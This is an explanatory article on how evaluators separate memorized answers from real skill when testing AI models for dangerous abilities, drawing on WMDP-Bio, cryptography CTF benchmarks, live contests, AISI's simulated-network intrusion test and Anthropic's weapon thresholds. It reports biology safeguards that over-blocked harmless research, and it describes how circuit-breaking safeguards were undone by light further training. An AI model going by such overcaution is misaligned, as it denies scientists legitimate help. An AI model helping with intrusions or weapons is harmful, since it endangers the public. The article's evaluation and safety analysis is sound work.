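The 30% is the best forecast of how the model will do on the next new conjecture in these fields. The extra 12 points on the older problems could come from recall, if the two sets are equally difficult. They could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 25 points. Reporting only the 42% might therefore overstate the model's competence. The best three proofs alone would not show how often it succeeds.

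A contest can meet some of these requirements. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI system attempted the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under the students' time limits. Scientific American reports that the system had no internet access or other tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. It solved five problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Readers can see that the problems were new, what help the system had and how it compared with people. But six problems from a school contest cover a narrow range.

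A single historic result is harder to put in context, because no set of matched problems exists for the Unique Games Conjecture. The closest substitute is to fix a list of open problems in advance, run the same model on all of them and publish every outcome. Outsiders could not do this when OpenAI published the October proofs, because it had not released the model that produced them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is working to release the model responsibly. Mathematicians could check the proofs without the model, but they could not find out how often it would succeed on problems they chose.

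## How does recall distort tests of dangerous skills?

Evaluators who want to forecast how a model will do on new mathematics can leave memorized problems out of the score. Developers and governments also test whether models could help people make weapons or break into computers, and a memorized answer may still matter in those tests. Suppose a model recites a hazardous procedure from a document in its training data. An evaluator who took this as evidence that the model could devise a new procedure would overstate its ability. But a user who could never have found the document now has the procedure, which is as dangerous as if the model had worked it out.

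### The model without the item and the user without the model

Counterfactual memorization compares a model that trained on an item with one that didn't. For dangerous skills, the evaluator also needs to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Safety researchers call this second difference uplift:

uplift = (people with the model) − (people without it)

The two can differ greatly. In this invented example, each task depends on one document, a rare manual for the first and the top result of a web search for the second.

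| Success rate | Rare manual | Top search result |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the document | 90% | 90% |
| Model trained without it | 10% | 10% |
| People with the first model | 60% | 62% |
| People without a model | 15% | 60% |

Recall accounts for 80 points on each task, but the uplift is 45 points on the first and 2 on the second. An evaluator who discarded both as contaminated would miss the 45-point uplift. A low recall figure isn't reassuring either, because a model that can work out unpublished answers may help people with tasks that no document covers.

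People without the model still have search engines and textbooks, so the comparison group should be able to use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly expect models that find hazardous information with a search tool to add little, because people could use the tool themselves. That is reasonable for a trained biologist, who knows what to look for and can follow a technical paper. A novice may need the model to explain the paper and correct mistakes, so the uplift depends on the user's expertise.

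### Biology questions that give away their answers

*Deep Ignorance* measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, which also takes practical skills.

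A model can get many of the answers right without knowing the facts. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. For example, suppose a question asks why bakers let dough rest, and the options are "to cool it", "to dry it", "to remove salt" and "to let the yeast produce gas, which makes the loaf lighter". The last option stands out even to a reader who has never baked and can't see the question.

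O'Brien and colleagues looked for such questions by showing three language models only the answer options. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. Memorized answers can't explain this for at least one model, Llama 3.3, because its reported training cutoff was three months before the benchmark's release. All three models were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers classed these 405 as answerable by shortcuts, and the other 868 questions form the robust subset.

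The researchers also made a version without answer options in the prompt. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would still score 25%, but the model can't compare the options. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

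These are the scores for their own model and for two versions trained on filtered data:

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full benchmark, 28 points above chance, but only 11 points above chance without the answer options. The two scores come from slightly different sets of questions, and the second format may be harder for other reasons. Still, a reader who saw only the first score could easily overestimate what the model knows.

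Some shortcuts remain in the robust subset. The published figures imply that the three models shown only the options still answered 27% to 34% of its questions correctly. Those models may guess better than the less capable model under test, but 25% is probably too low a baseline for this subset.

### What filtered training data adds

The filtered models show how well the same kind of model does without the relevant texts. O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to 8% or 9% of the documents. The weak filter was the same for most of training, but in the last stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

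Without answer options, the strong filter lowered the score by 12 points, to chance level. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, as measured by the broad multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%, and the filtered models scored 43.2% and 44.8%. The 12 points are therefore a fair estimate of how much the unfiltered model had learned about these questions from the removed texts.

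The strong filter also lowered the score on shortcut questions by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the robust subset. A model that relied only on the length or style of the options would have lost little. The unfiltered model probably knew enough biology to recognize which option was true. Discarding the shortcut questions therefore removes some evidence of knowledge along with the guesswork.

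The filter might also have removed texts that taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so a lack of multiple-choice training doesn't explain it.

This baseline can't separate recall from competence, because the filter removed a whole topic. The unfiltered model could have memorized individual facts from those texts, or learned enough about the subject to work out the answers. The difference may not matter for estimating uplift. The filtered models also did well on a separate set of questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a user who already has hazardous documents might still get help from a model that wasn't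 trained on them.

A model can score low on a test and still have the knowledge. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on hazardous topics. It lowered the unfiltered model's scores too, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. Evaluators of dangerous skills can therefore mistake suppressed knowledge for ignorance, an error that is rare in mathematics.

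### Security challenges with published solutions

Many cybersecurity tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Contest organizers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or behind weak encryption, and contestants prove they have found the flaw by submitting the string. After a contest, organizers and players often publish solutions, which can end up in training data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, tested 17 models on 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Each model had three attempts at each challenge and up to 100 actions per attempt. If models were recalling the solutions, one would expect higher scores on those 85, but the scores were lower:

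| Model | Official solution online | No official solution online |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 67.7% |
| o3 (high effort) | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The same was true of all 17 models, going by the number of challenges they solved. (For DeepSeek-V3, the paper gives the same percentage for both groups, but 9 out of 65 is 13.8%, not 10.6%.) Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores.

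The comparison doesn't support this, because the researchers do not report matching the two groups for difficulty. A published solution is unlikely to make a challenge harder for a model, so a gap of 20 points suggests that the 85 challenges were harder to begin with. If their difficulty lowered a model's score by 35 points and recall raised it by 15, the model would still score 20 points lower on them, and the comparison would not reveal the contamination. The other 65 challenges may also be contaminated, since players could have published solutions even if the organizers did not.

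Contest scoreboards could help separate recall from difficulty. For 100 of the challenges, Wang and colleagues have results from the ten best contestants, who competed before the official solutions came out and solved 81.2% on average. If these contestants also did 20 points worse on the challenges that now have solutions, difficulty would explain the models' whole gap. If they did 35 points worse, recall might have helped the models by about 15 points.

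*AICrypto* also contains 30 proof problems from university courses that had never appeared online. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% on these, compared with 94.0% for the top students. These scores are better evidence of competence, although writing a proof is a different skill from breaking a flawed system.

The failures suggest that models sometimes recalled a method without checking that it applied. On one challenge, o4-mini tried a well-known attack without first testing for the conditions the attack requires. This is like applying the original method to the cycling problem after Beth's start has changed. But a remembered attack could succeed against a real system that meets the conditions, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss the skill just because the method is old.

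### Live contests

To rule out memorized solutions, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in five live contests in 2025. To keep the agents from crowding the scoreboard, all of them shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 older challenges from 2017 to 2023. Every combination of model and agent program did better on the older ones.

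The live challenges serve as controls, but they may have been harder than the old ones. Ratings on a website that tracks contests suggest that the old and new contests were about equally hard overall, but a contest's rating reveals little about the difficulty of its individual challenges. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of contamination.

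The researchers tried to isolate recall by telling two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about the older challenges. The success rate of one agent program fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they attribute largely to contamination. But an instruction can't remove a memorized solution from a model, and it may also reduce the model's use of general security knowledge. The drop was only 14 fewer successes out of 360, so it could be due to chance. Giving the same instruction on live challenges would show how much it lowers scores when there is no solution to recall.

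The low scores on live challenges are also out of date. GPT-5, a newer model, finished 25th in one of the hardest contests of 2025. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the later model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Recall may not explain the whole 61-point gap, because the original test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and the rebuilt version may be harder as well as newer. The 39.0% matters more than the gap for judging danger, because it estimates how often the model succeeds on flaws it probably never saw in training.

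### A network with no planted route

Every CTF challenge has an intended solution, which someone may eventually publish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted way in and had stronger security controls than the institute's first simulation. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth.

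There was no intended route for the models to recall. They could still have recalled common attack techniques or published software flaws, as a human attacker would. AISI found that both models also did original security research, so known flaws are unlikely to explain the whole result. Their success without a planted route also shows that they could choose and combine techniques on a network they had not seen, as an attacker needs to do.

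The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which in public use are meant to stop them from helping with attacks. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Repeating the test on one network measures how consistently the models can break into it, but not what share of other companies' networks they could break into.

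Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because evaluators can mean different things by "hardened", and Zero Energy had no active defenders.

The difference matters because OpenAI reserves its highest cyber-risk level, Critical, for models with either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Reciting a published attack would not meet either condition. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for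 the model. AISI considers its own result to support that rating for both models.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. It puts a model in category CB-1 if the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher category, CB-2, is for models that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

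Reciting the relevant knowledge accurately and explaining it to a beginner may be enough for CB-1, even if the model has never solved a new problem in biology. An evaluator who removed every question the model had seen in training could therefore underrate the risk. CB-2 depends on whether the model can solve research problems with no published solution, and high scores on familiar questions are weak evidence of that.

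In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Reaching CB-1 was therefore enough to justify precautions, without any need to show that the model could invent something new.

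Neither category is easy to judge. Anthropic held its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for novel weapons, so anyone comparing two models' ratings should check that Anthropic used the same threshold for both.

Anthropic also applied the second baseline in its decision about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. It considered the uplift limited for people "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons. A benchmark like WMDP-Bio can't measure that uplift because it has no human participants.

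### Does a model help novices in the laboratory?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others none, and compare how they do. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

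A trial that compares people with and without a model's help is a useful check on benchmark scores. A model can answer a written question correctly and still fail to help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong. Handling equipment takes practice, and novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when the advice is wrong. The trial counts recalled and reasoned advice equally, as an estimate of uplift should.

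But the models may have helped even though the trial found no significant difference. Suppose half the participants used a model and 10% of the others completed the tasks. The models would have had to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A rise from 10% to 15% would probably have gone unnoticed, though it could matter a great deal if many people tried something dangerous.

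The models were also from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result can't show that current models are safe. It doesn't cover trained scientists, who may ask better questions and need help with different steps.

### Missed skills and false alarms

Evaluators often can't tell whether a model succeeded at a dangerous task through recall. If they dismiss a real skill as recall, the developer may release the model without enough protection. If they mistake recall for a skill that works on new cases, the developer may restrict a model that poses little extra danger.

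When one error is much worse than the other, the evaluator doesn't need to be sure. If p is the probability that the skill is real, precautions are worthwhile when:

p × (cost of missing a real skill) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If missing a real skill is as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, an evaluator should recommend precautions only when the probability that the skill is real is more than 50%. If missing a real skill is 50 times as bad, the probability only has to be more than about 2%. An evaluator who thinks a success was 90% likely to be recall would then still recommend precautions, because a 10% chance of a real skill is well above 2%. The same evidence would be far too weak to support a claim that the model is good at biology.

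False alarms still do harm, because a developer may respond to a high risk rating by adding filters that also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The earlier blocks had presumably denied scientists help with a lot of harmless research.

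Recalled answers can also be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This doesn't establish that anyone was building a weapon. But if a model gives such users accurate help, that help is about as dangerous whether or not it was in the training data.

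The right precaution depends on how strong the evidence of a dangerous skill is. Monitoring suspicious requests burdens honest users little, so even a small chance that the skill is real can justify it. Withholding a model from everyone is a much greater burden and requires better evidence, which evaluators can often get by writing new tasks. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professor and teaching assistants spent about 50 hours creating the 30 unpublished proof problems for *AICrypto*, a small effort compared with the harm of withholding a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.
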